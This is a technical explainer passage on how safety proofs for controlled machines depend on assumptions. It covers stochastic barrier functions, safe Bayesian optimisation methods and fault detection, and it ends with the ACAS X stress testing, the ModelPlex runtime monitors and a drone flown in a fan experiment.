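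Engineers can instead bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, K. The proofs require the controller to choose commands that keep h from falling too fast, on average, from one step to the next. For example, suppose a drone is hovering 2 metres from a wall, and h is its distance from the wall. Its controller keeps the expected value of h from falling, but gusts move the drone at random at each step.

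An older bound uses Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative quantity ever reaches a high value if its average never rises. Here that quantity is B − h, where h is the drone's distance from the wall and B is the largest value h can take. The probability of a collision is then at most 1 − h₀/B, where h₀ is the starting distance. If the drone starts 2 metres from the wall and can never be more than 4 metres from it, the bound is 50%, however long it flies.

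The 2024 paper uses Freedman's inequality instead. This needs two more facts about the noise, a limit σ on the standard deviation of h at each step and a limit δ on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. With m = h₀/δ and s = Kσ²/δ², the probability of a collision is at most

(s/(m + s))^(m + s) × eᵐ.

If σ is 1 centimetre, δ is 5 centimetres and the drone takes 50 steps per second, the bound is about 0.24% for one minute, 52% for ten minutes and 90% for an hour. The new bound is far better than the old one for a short flight but worse for an hour-long one. A customer who reads "99.7% safe" therefore needs to know that the figure covers one minute.

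This theorem doesn't require the exact noise distribution. Cosner and colleagues simulated a simple system with three different distributions that satisfied the same limits, and their bound held for all three over 400 steps. They also simulated a simplified walking robot 5,000 times. The bounds were often well above the failure rates in the simulations, which makes them conservative but not wrong.

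In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) had earlier pointed out that a filter can overstate a robot's safety if it puts the robot's average position into the barrier function. They simulated a four-legged robot on a path 1 metre wide, with the barrier function h = 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line. If the robot is in the middle on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, h at its average position is 0.25, but the average of h is 0.21 because deviations to either side lower it. Their filter subtracts a correction for this difference, and in 50 trials it produced fewer and smaller violations than the uncorrected filter.

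The correction depends on the mean and variance of the noise, estimated from 15 minutes of simulated walking, and on the assumption that each step's error is independent of the others. The noise estimate included the difference between the full robot and the simplified model that the filter used. That difference probably repeats with each stride, so the independence assumption is doubtful.

Both papers also assume that the controller knows the current state exactly and that chance affects only the next state. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) drops this assumption by applying the barrier condition to a Kalman filter's estimate of the state. It derives a probability of safety from the filter's calculated error statistics, which are correct only if the filter's model of the machine and its sensors is correct. According to *Probabilistic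 Control Barrier Functions* (2025), methods that use only the average of the noise can be too cautious when engineers know more about the noise than that, and can't be applied when they don't know the average.

A wrong average can matter more than a wrong variance. Suppose the drone holds its position using a speed estimate that is wrong by 5 centimetres per second, so that it drifts towards the wall without correcting itself. The drift is 1 millimetre per step, a tenth of the random movement. But it accumulates while the random movements largely cancel out, so the drone reaches the wall after about 40 seconds, within the minute for which the bound gave a risk of at most 0.24%.

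## Wrong statistical assumptions in controllers that learn

Engineers often tune a controller's settings by testing them on the machine itself, because no simulation matches the machine exactly. Each test takes time and wears out hardware, so they want to run as few as possible. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting to try. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used it on real hardware.

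Because a bad setting can crash the machine, safe Bayesian optimisation tries only settings that its statistical model predicts to be safe, with an allowance for the model's uncertainty. Whether that allowance is large enough depends on assumptions about a function that nobody has measured yet.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Suppose the cart moves toward the wall at 10 m/s, and an engineer tunes how far from the wall it applies its full brake of 5 m/s². Braking later saves time. The result of each trial is the distance left between the stopped cart and the wall, which must not fall below zero. Trials at 16, 15, 14 and 13 metres leave 6, 5, 4 and 3 metres, and the engineer wants to try 11.

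Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this problem, in 2015. It fits a Gaussian process to the results, a model that gives a predicted result μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting. Near settings that the engineer has already tried, σ is small, and it grows further away. SafeOpt then calculates a lower bound on the result,

ℓ = μ − βσ,

where β is the number of standard deviations allowed for error. If the model predicts μ = 1 metre and σ = 0.3 metres for braking at 11 metres, the lower bound is 0.4 metres with β = 2, so the trial may go ahead. With β = 4 it is −0.2 metres, which rules the trial out.

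Each round has four steps:

1. Update the Gaussian process and calculate the lower bound and the upper bound, μ + βσ, for every setting on a grid.
2. Enlarge the set of settings considered safe. The original SafeOpt starts from the lower bound at a setting already in the set and subtracts the most that the result could change on the way to a new one. A popular variant just checks whether the new setting's own lower bound clears the threshold.
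3. Within this set, pick out the settings that might be the best and those that might reveal further safe settings.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

The engineer has to supply at least one safe setting to start from. If β is large enough, the true function lies between the bounds at every setting and after every trial, with a probability the engineer chooses, such as 99%. The probability that SafeOpt makes no unsafe trial is then at least as high.

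But suppose the last 2 metres of floor are oily and the brake slows the cart at only 1 m/s² there. None of the first four trials reached the oil. If the cart starts braking at 11 metres, it enters the oil at about 3.2 m/s and hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s. With β = 2, SafeOpt would have allowed this trial.

### The constant that replaced the proved bound

The theorem doesn't leave β to the engineer's taste. One proved formula is

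β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here R limits the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. K is a matrix of the correlations the model assigns between results at the settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. B is an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, which measures how large and rough the function is. The second term is never negative, so β is at least B.

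Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced this β with a heuristic. Several set it to 2, and others to 3 or 4. In a later summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest this was because the older formulas gave very large values or were hard to calculate. But the theorem no longer applies with an arbitrary constant. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution at one setting, whereas SafeOpt needs its bounds to hold at all settings at once.

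To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average, so that much of the range was unsafe, and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function with fresh noise. They scored performance by how far the algorithm got from the threshold towards the function's maximum.

| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
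|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the engineer has asked for a failure probability of at most 1%. The average over all functions, 0.859%, meets that target, but the theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately, and more than 13% of runs failed on the worst function. The rate for each function matters because an engineer has one machine, which may resemble the worst function.

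Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant β often works in practice and that researchers have used it to tune real robots. They conclude that such algorithms behave cautiously, which may be enough if a crash causes only a short delay. SafeOpt is intended for users who can't tolerate even one crash, so they can't adjust β by observing failures.

### A smoothness bound that engineers cannot derive

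Using the proved β requires a value for B. The norm in question belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from a kernel. The kernel k(x, x′) is the engineer's choice of how closely the results at two settings should be related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which is 1 when the settings are equal and falls off in a bell shape as they move apart, over a distance called the length scale. Functions in the space are sums of such bells, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), or limits of such sums, and the square of the norm is

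‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A single bell of height 10 has a norm of 10. A function that changes steeply also has a large norm. If the kernel gives two neighbouring settings a correlation of 0.99 and their results differ by 1, the norm must be at least 1/√(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 7.1. With a length scale a third as long, the correlation is about 0.91 and the minimum norm is 2.4. The machine is the same in both cases, so the norm depends partly on the engineer's choice of kernel.

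This calculation also shows why trials can't give an upper limit on the norm. Data can prove that the norm is at least some value, but a steep stretch between or beyond the measured settings could make it much larger. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy with a penalty on rapid variation, and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into an upper limit.

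Guessing high doesn't solve the problem either. With B = 20, only twice the true norm, more than two-thirds of the runs in the table never started. An engineer also can't tell whether 20 is above the true norm.

No value of B is correct for the cart if the engineer uses the squared-exponential kernel. Every function in the kernel's space is smooth, but the cart's curve has a kink at 12 metres, where the oil begins to matter. Functions in the space can approximate the kinked curve arbitrarily closely, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves.

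A correct norm isn't sufficient if the kernel is wrong. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the true norm but set the length scale four times too long, and unsafe trials occurred again. It is unclear how often, because they report 12.57% of all runs but only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, and an average can't be higher than the worst case.

### LoSBO replaces the norm with a slope limit

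Fiedler and colleagues' own repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. The engineer supplies two numbers. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the result can change per unit change in the setting, and E is the largest possible measurement error. After a trial at x with measured result y, LoSBO counts a new setting x′ as safe if

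y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ the threshold.

The proof is that the true result at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L × |x − x′|. If E and L are right, every trial is safe with certainty. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, so a poor kernel or an arbitrary β can slow the search but can't cause a crash. The freedom to choose the kernel and β without affecting safety probably explains why LoSBO scored higher in the table than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

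An engineer who looked only at the cart's first four trials would set L = 1, because braking one metre later in those trials reduced the remaining distance by exactly one metre. With perfect measurements, the trial at 13 metres would then certify every setting down to 10 metres, where the cart hits the wall at 4 m/s. An engineer who knows that the brake achieves between 1 and 5 m/s² everywhere on the floor can work out that braking one metre later reduces the remaining distance by at most 5/1 = 5 metres. With L = 5, LoSBO certifies 12.4 metres, then 11.92 and then 11.6, where the cart stops just at the wall.

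In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions and added 10%, and they set E to twice the true noise limit. The zeros in LoSBO's row therefore confirm the theorem when its assumptions are correct. Two of the SafeOpt rows come from runs with wrong assumptions, so the table doesn't show how the two methods compare when both are given bad guesses. As the cart example shows, LoSBO with too small an L fails in the same way as SafeOpt with too small a B.

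LoSBO also requires bounded noise, and Gaussian noise is unbounded. SafeOpt's theorem allows unbounded noise as long as large errors are rare enough.

### PACSBO estimates the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, keep the norm but estimate it during tuning. The norm of the fitted curve would be too low an estimate, because it approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate. Instead, they generate many random functions that fit the measured points, calculate the norm of each, and take the average plus a statistical margin. The method is most cautious when it has the least data. In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to be at least 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

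The estimate is valid only if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail, especially when the function is very rough and there are few trials. The random functions' behavior away from the measured points depends on a range of coefficients that the designer picks. Tokmak and colleagues leave a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

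Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) supplied such a proof in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, assuming instead that the norms of the true function and of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. For the cart, the generator would have to produce curves of each roughness about as often as real floors do. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody has access to nature's distribution and that their generator only approximates it.

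They tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions. It was too low for 2 of them (1%), well within the 10% they allowed. But they built these functions from random coefficients, much like the random functions used for the estimate, so the test is weak evidence about a real machine. With the settings in their experiments, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, a probability of only 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, that every trial will be safe. On a real pendulum, all 30 trials were safe.

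### Conformal methods limit the rate of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give up on avoiding every unsafe trial. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of unsafe trials below a limit that the engineer chooses, whatever the unknown function looks like. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's error bounds according to how often they have recently failed.

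The algorithm keeps a running score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one, and β increases with the score. Once the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the algorithm may use only the settings the engineer knew to be safe at the start.

Suppose the engineer allows 30% of 50 trials to be unsafe, the score starts at zero, and the update rate is 2, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. β also starts at zero, so the algorithm tries anything whose predicted result is safe, with no allowance for error. One unsafe trial raises the score to about 1.45 and sends the algorithm back to a known safe setting. That safe trial lowers the score to 0.90, where β is about 1.6, and another lowers it to 0.35, where β is about 0.45. The proof works because an unsafe trial is impossible while the score is 1 or more. This limits how high the score can rise, so at most 15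 of the 50 trials can be unsafe.

In that experiment both algorithms used a kernel three times too wide. SafeOpt's value of B would have been right for the correct kernel, but for a long stretch more than 30% of its trials were unsafe. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its limit and found a setting that reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee assumption-free, but it avoids assumptions only about the unknown function. The algorithm needs a fallback setting that is known to be safe and stays safe throughout. It also needs either exact feedback on whether each trial was safe, or independent measurement errors with a known limit on how often large ones occur. The machine must also survive its unsafe trials, because later trials are needed to bring down the share of unsafe ones. In one of their applications, film recommendation,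 an unsafe trial is a film that the user rates below 4 out of 5. A limit of 30% may be tolerable there, but it would allow the cart to hit the wall 15 times.

### Whether interpretable assumptions are safer

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can prove an assumption about the real world, but engineers must at least be able to judge whether it is realistic. On this view, a slope limit is safer than a norm bound because an engineer can understand it.

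The comparison between LoSBO and SafeOpt doesn't isolate that advantage, since LoSBO's assumption about the function is weaker as well as easier to interpret. It is weaker because a norm bound implies a slope limit (for the squared-exponential kernel, L is at most B divided by the length scale). Later work by Tokmak and colleagues also uses an assumption weaker than a typical guess for B. It fixes no limit on the norm in advance and, in their experiments, allowed for values of up to 500. But an engineer standing next to the cart can't tell whether that assumption holds.

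Menn and colleagues tested a version of LoSBO with several safety limits on an Opel Astra driving laps of a test track. They used it to tune the steering controller, which had to keep the car within 2 metres of its planned path and turn without violent swings after a simulated disturbance. They set the slope limits from expert knowledge and simulations. The car never broke a safety limit in 15 laps with one adjustable parameter and 13 laps with three. With one parameter, the best setting improved the tracking score by 70%.

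This is encouraging but weak evidence for the slope limits. A method with a 2% chance of a violation on each lap would still complete 28 laps with no violations more than half the time. In the simulations, SafeOpt had no violations either, despite its unjustified β. Faults in the car's communication system also fed false measurements into the tuning. If any of these exceeded the true value by more than the assumed noise limit, the theorem no longer applied, and the car stayed safe for some other reason.

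Tokmak and colleagues object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. In their example, a system multiplies its deviation from a target by a factor a at every step. With a = 0.9999, the deviation shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Many controllers have such a boundary between stable and unstable settings, and the result changes most sharply near that boundary, where a wrong Lipschitz constant does the most harm. Trials on the safe side give little warning of this change. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that estimating the constant from trials is circular, because those trials must already be safe.

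The objection is right about trials, but engineers can also learn about a slope in other ways. They can inspect the floor for oil, measure the weakest braking on it and calculate L = 5 before the cart moves. If they know that the tuning range includes an unstable region, they can shorten the range. They could also infer from this that the norm is large, but they couldn't calculate a value for B. A slope limit is therefore safer only if someone does this work, because an engineer who understands the assumption but estimates L = 1 from four trials will still crash the cart.

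## How engineers find out that a model is wrong

Engineers can see oil on a floor, but a weak brake, a late signal or an unexpected wind is harder to see, so they have to detect it from the way the machine moves. They don't need to know the correct model to do this, because a single observation that is impossible under the assumed model shows that the model is wrong.

### Testing the uncertainty set against recorded data

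Before they rely on a guarantee, engineers can check whether any model in its uncertainty set could have produced the data they recorded from the real machine. If none could, no model in the set describes the machine correctly. This test is called model invalidation.

Suppose the cart's designers assume a braking deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s² and a position sensor that is off by at most 0.1 metres. They brake the cart fully from exactly 10 m/s for one second. The model predicts that the cart travels between 7 and 8 metres in that time. The measured distance is the difference between two sensor readings, so it can be off by up to 0.2 metres. Any measurement from 6.8 to 8.2 metres is therefore consistent with the model, but a measurement of 8.5 metres would refute it.

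*Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) discusses an example in which a quantity x is assumed to shrink according to ẋ = −px³, with p between 0.5 and 2. Measurements put x between 0.85 and 0.95 at the start and between 0.55 and 0.65 at time 4. Under the solution x(t) = x₀/√(1 + 2ptx₀²), even the highest starting value and the lowest p give an x of about 0.44 at time 4, so no p in the assumed range fits the data. A p of about 0.2 would fit, but a different equation or a faulty sensor could also explain the measurements. The mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

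Few real models have a solution that fits on one line. Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, automate the test for machines that switch between modes, such as a heating system whose pumps turn on and off:

1. Record the commands and the sensor readings over a stretch of time.
2. Treat everything else as unknown: the true states, the noise, the uncertain parameters and the active mode. Limit each to its assumed range.
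3. Have a solver search for values of the unknowns that satisfy the model's equations at every time step.
4. If no such values exist, reject the model.

If the model and its ranges are right, the true values are always a solution, so the test never raises a false alarm.

### Why data can refute a model but never confirm it

If the solver does find a solution, the engineer learns only that the model could have produced this recording, and a different model could have produced it too. Suppose the cart's brake really delivers 3.8 m/s², outside the assumed range. In the one-second test the cart travels 8.1 metres and the sensor reads between 7.9 and 8.3, so the recording will often fit the model. But if this cart brakes from 10 m/s with the 12.5 metres of floor that the guarantee requires, it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s.

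A longer test separates the two brakes. After t seconds, the weaker brake has let the cart travel 0.1t² metres further than the weakest brake in the model would. Sensor errors can hide a difference of up to 0.4 metres, so a test lasting just over two seconds is certain to expose the fault. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault T-detectable if no recording of T time steps could come from both the healthy and the faulty machine. Engineers can then detect the fault within T time steps of its onset, and they need to check only the latest T readings instead of the whole history. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) uses the same idea to tell one fault from another.

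A detectable fault can still do harm before it is detected. If the cart performs its two-second test during a real emergency stop, it has travelled 12.4 of its 12.5 metres by the time detection is certain and is still moving at 2.4 m/s. Engineers therefore have to run the test earlier, on open floor.

Some faults have no finite T. Harirchi and Ozay give the example of a heating valve that can no longer close completely. Until the valve is ordered to close, the faulty system behaves exactly like a healthy one, so no amount of data will reveal the fault. They therefore weaken the requirement so that the fault must be detectable only if the valve receives an order to close. This is reasonable for a valve because the fault does no harm until then, but it is less reassuring for a brake, because the fault may first show up when the brake has to work.

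The same asymmetry applies to barrier functions trained from samples. According to *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), one state that violates the barrier condition proves the function invalid, but engineers must show that the condition holds everywhere to prove it valid.

Passing many tests can still support a statement about probability. In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025), a candidate barrier function is tested on many randomly drawn versions of the system and is validated only if it passes on all of them. It is then valid for the true system with high probability. In general, if the failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of passing 1,146 independent tests would be below one in 100,000. Reducing that chance to one in 10 billion takes only twice as many tests, but showing that the failure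 rate is below 0.1%, with the same confidence as before, takes about ten times as many. These results depend on another assumption about the world, that the engineers draw their tests from the conditions the machine will meet.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Model invalidation tests a model against real data. In falsification, engineers assume the model is correct and test the controller by searching in a simulator for a sequence of disturbances that makes it violate its specification.

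A well-documented case is ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their height. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes for the US Federal Aviation Administration, looking for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Such events are too rare for random simulation to find efficiently. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reliably estimating a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters.

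Adaptive stress testing replaces random sampling with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a high reward. For ACAS X it worked as follows:

1. The simulator places two aircraft in an encounter drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic, which its developers had fitted to radar data.
2. At each one-second step, for up to 50 steps, the search program selects how the pilots manoeuvre when they are not following an instruction.
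3. It earns the logarithm of each manoeuvre's probability density. At the end it earns a bonus for a near-collision, or pays a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
4. It repeats the encounter 2,000 times, favouring choices that led to high totals, and returns the best sequence it has found.

The penalty guides the search towards near-collisions before it has found one. The logarithms steer it towards likely sequences, because their sum is the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability density. Without them, the search could return absurd cases, such as a pilot deliberately diving at another aircraft. The prototype was a sealed program with a hidden internal state, so Lee and colleagues had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. Replaying the same seeds recreates the encounter exactly.

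The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. The search steered the aircraft towards near-collisions, so the 18% is not an estimate of collision risk. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 0.017% of about 6 million ordinary simulated encounters.

In some of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction and kept converging. Aircraft coordinate their instructions in pairs, and the messages can conflict when there are three. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real weaknesses.

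Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, and rewarded the search for finding cases where only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. With the roles reversed, it found 39 that happened only with TCAS. ACAS X is safer overall, but it alerts later to spare pilots unnecessary warnings, and this sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

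In the other 82 two-aircraft searches, nobody knows whether a near-collision was impossible or the program failed to find one. The search also can't find an error that the simulator leaves out. This simulator had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones, so no choice of manoeuvres could have exposed a weakness to sensor noise or to a pilot who ignores the alarm. The simulator could also be too pessimistic. It left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful, so sudden aggressive manoeuvres were more common in it than in real flight.

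Engineers need real flights to correct such errors. The review describes two flight-test campaigns during the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, with 279 scripted encounters in total. The developers used the data to update and validate their simulation tools. The test pilots flew only encounters in which the aircraft stayed a safe distance apart, so these flights could not reproduce the near-collisions from the search. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, and this trial showed that the alert logic and the software that tracks other aircraft still needed changes.

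### Monitors derived from a proof

Tests before use cannot cover later changes in conditions, such as a floor becoming wet. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation that the machine's behaviour still fits the model. If they write the monitor's rules by hand, a rule may seem sensible but not match the conditions the proof requires.

ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives a monitor's rules from the verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents it as a way to transfer a safety proof from a model to a real machine. The monitor compares the machine's state before and after each control cycle. The machine complies with the model if some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. ModelPlex turns this condition into plain arithmetic that a computer can check in real time, and proves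 that the result is correct.

A toy model from Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, shows what such rules look like. A robot drives towards an obstacle at distance d and sets its speed directly, up to a maximum V. Its controller acts at least once every T seconds. It may choose any speed up to V if d is at least TV, and otherwise it must stop. With V = 2 m/s and T = 0.5 seconds, the robot may move only if it has at least 1 metre left. The model yields two checks:

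- The controller monitor checks each new command before it takes effect. The speed must be zero, or at most 2 m/s with at least 1 metre remaining.
- The plant monitor checks what happened afterwards. At most 0.5 seconds may have passed, and the distance must have fallen by exactly the speed multiplied by the time.

If the robot starts a cycle 3 metres from an obstacle and drives towards it at 2 m/s for 0.5 seconds, the next reading should be 2 metres. If the reading is 1.8 metres, no run of the model matches it, and the safety proof no longer covers the robot. The controller monitor can prevent a bad command, but the plant monitor can detect a wrong model only after the robot has moved.

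No real robot follows its model exactly, so engineers have to build a tolerance into the model before they prove it safe. Bohrer and colleagues did this for a robot that accelerates, brakes and follows arcs between waypoints. Their model lets the robot stray up to a fixed distance from the ideal arc, 1 metre in the experiments. They proved that the robot obeys the speed limit at each waypoint and can always reach the next one. The second proof matters because a monitor that stopped the robot permanently would also keep it within the speed limits. Their tools also proved that the monitor's machine code matches the model, so the software that plans and steers needs no proof.

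The monitor was tested with a simulated car on three courses. The table gives the share of plant checks that failed for two versions of one steering controller and for amateur human drivers.

| Course | Slower controller | Faster controller | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, medium turns | 8.23% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns at low speed | 3.95% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves at high speed | 66% | 66% | 48% |

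The car braked when a check failed, and it never violated the safety requirement. On the two slower courses, the proof covered more than 90% of the slower controller's checks. But on the fast course, where both versions of the controller averaged 29.5 m/s, the proof did not apply two-thirds of the time, so the absence of violations there is a test result, not a consequence of the theorem. Bohrer and colleagues write that braking after a failed plant check has no comparably strong guarantee unless engineers make further assumptions.

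The monitor compares sensor readings, not true positions, so the theorem also assumes perfect sensing. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines whose controllers observe only part of the state.

### Testing a filter's prediction errors

Many machines already contain a model that constantly makes predictions. A Kalman filter, for example, predicts each sensor reading before it arrives and calculates how large the prediction error should typically be. If the filter's model is right, the errors average zero, have the calculated spread and are independent. Engineers can test this by dividing each error by its calculated standard deviation and squaring the result. The squares should average about 1, and for 25 readings of a single quantity, their sum should stay below about 44 in 99% of cases.

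This test looks for errors that are too large overall. To detect a small shift in one direction, engineers can average the errors, but they have to wait for enough readings. Suppose the cart's filter receives 50 readings per second, and its model implies prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If something the model leaves out shifts every error by 0.05 metres, a single reading gives very little evidence of the shift, because it is only half the standard deviation.

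| Alarm threshold | Readings for an even chance of detection | Distance travelled at 10 m/s | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 36 | 7.2 m | about 14 an hour |
| 5 standard deviations | 100 | 20 m | about one in 40 days |

The false-alarm figures assume that the filter tests separate blocks of readings one after another. If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, the lower threshold makes the cart nearly useless. The higher threshold is safe only if the cart has much more free floor. If the cart takes another 10 metres to stop, it needs to be about 30 metres from the wall when the error begins for an even chance of stopping in time.

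Harirchi and Ozay write that most fault-detection methods compare some kind of prediction error with a threshold. They add that engineers usually analyse only the long-run behaviour of these methods, which gives no limit on how long detection can take. Their own method gives such a limit for T-detectable faults, but it needs firm bounds on the noise, which Gaussian noise doesn't have.

The test also depends on the noise figures in the filter. If the designer sets the assumed noise too high, every prediction error looks normal, including those caused by a wrong model.

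### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the machine has something safer to do. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple controller designed for safety is the fallback. A decision module switches to the fallback when the situation becomes critical and switches back once it is clearly safe again. Engineers don't need to prove anything about the complex controller, because the module takes control away from it in time. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) points out that RSS fits this scheme. The module uses the safe-gap formula to decide when to switch, and braking is the fallback.

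They also stack several fallbacks, each with weaker assumptions and a weaker guarantee than the one before. Their example is a car that has to pull over and stop at a given place. The upper layer guarantees that the car gets there without a collision, as long as the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the car switches to the RSS following rule, which still guarantees that it won't collide but not that it will reach the stopping place. Eberhart and colleagues prove both guarantees. In the subdivided operating domains of Koopman and colleagues, a car that detects ice similarly switches to a proof that uses larger gaps between cars.

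The lowest layer still has assumptions. The RSS rule works only if the follower brakes at the assumed rate, so the pull-over car can handle an unpredictable neighbour but not unexpected ice. The cart's only fallback is its brake. If the monitor's alarm means that the brake is weak, the fallback relies on the part that just failed the test, and it can work only if the designers based its stopping distance on a weaker brake than the one in the main proof. Some machines can't use stopping as a fallback at all. A drone, for example, falls if it switches off its motors.

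### The drone and the fan

A flight experiment shows what an online check can add to a proof that already allows for disturbances. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a small drone that learned to follow a changing target height in a room while staying off the floor and below 2.8 metres. The researchers computed a safe set by assuming that unmodelled forces could accelerate the drone up or down by as much as 2 m/s², in whichever direction was worst. Inside this set, the learning program could take any action. At the edge, a safety controller took over with the best response to the worst disturbance.

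The disturbance bound of 2 m/s² was generous for normal flight. About 45 seconds in, the experimenters switched on a fan on the ground, blowing at the drone from the side and slightly upward. The drone used some of its thrust to stay level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. The effect was stronger near the floor. With the safety controller alone, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With an online check of the disturbance bound, the drone detected the mismatch, climbed away and avoided the area near the floor for the rest of the flight.

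The check estimates the unmodelled force at each height and speed with a Gaussian process, the statistical model that SafeOpt also uses. The drone then calculates its confidence that the true force lies within the assumed bound. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even in the middle of the safe set. Suppose the bound is a 95% interval. If new measurements move the estimate by one standard deviation, the confidence falls to about 83%, and a move of two standard deviations lowers it to about 48%. A threshold just below 95% triggers the safety controller at minor deviations, while a low one lets the drone fly further into conditions where its guarantee may be false.

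In another flight, the check corrected a mistake in the system's own learning. The drone started with a cautious bound and after 10 seconds replaced it with one learned from its first few measurements. The new bound was too narrow. The measured forces soon came close to its limits, so the safety controller kept the drone away from the floor until the system calculated a better bound from 20 seconds of data. In the meantime, the drone could not follow its target at low heights, but it didn't crash. Calculating a new safe set took about two seconds, but Fisac and colleagues note that it can take minutes, so a machine needs a faster check to protect it until the new set is ready.

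The fan experiment is strong evidence that a worst-case proof can fail when its bound is wrong and that checking the bound can prevent the crash, but weaker evidence that the check works in general. The fan's effect faded with height, so the drone could escape by climbing, whereas a failing motor would have affected it at every height. A motion-capture system also gave the drone its exact position and speed, so measurement errors did not affect the result. The drone used only a local version of the check, which tests the bound at the current state. Fisac and colleagues derived a stronger version that covers a whole set of states, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time.

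### When the monitor shares the model's error

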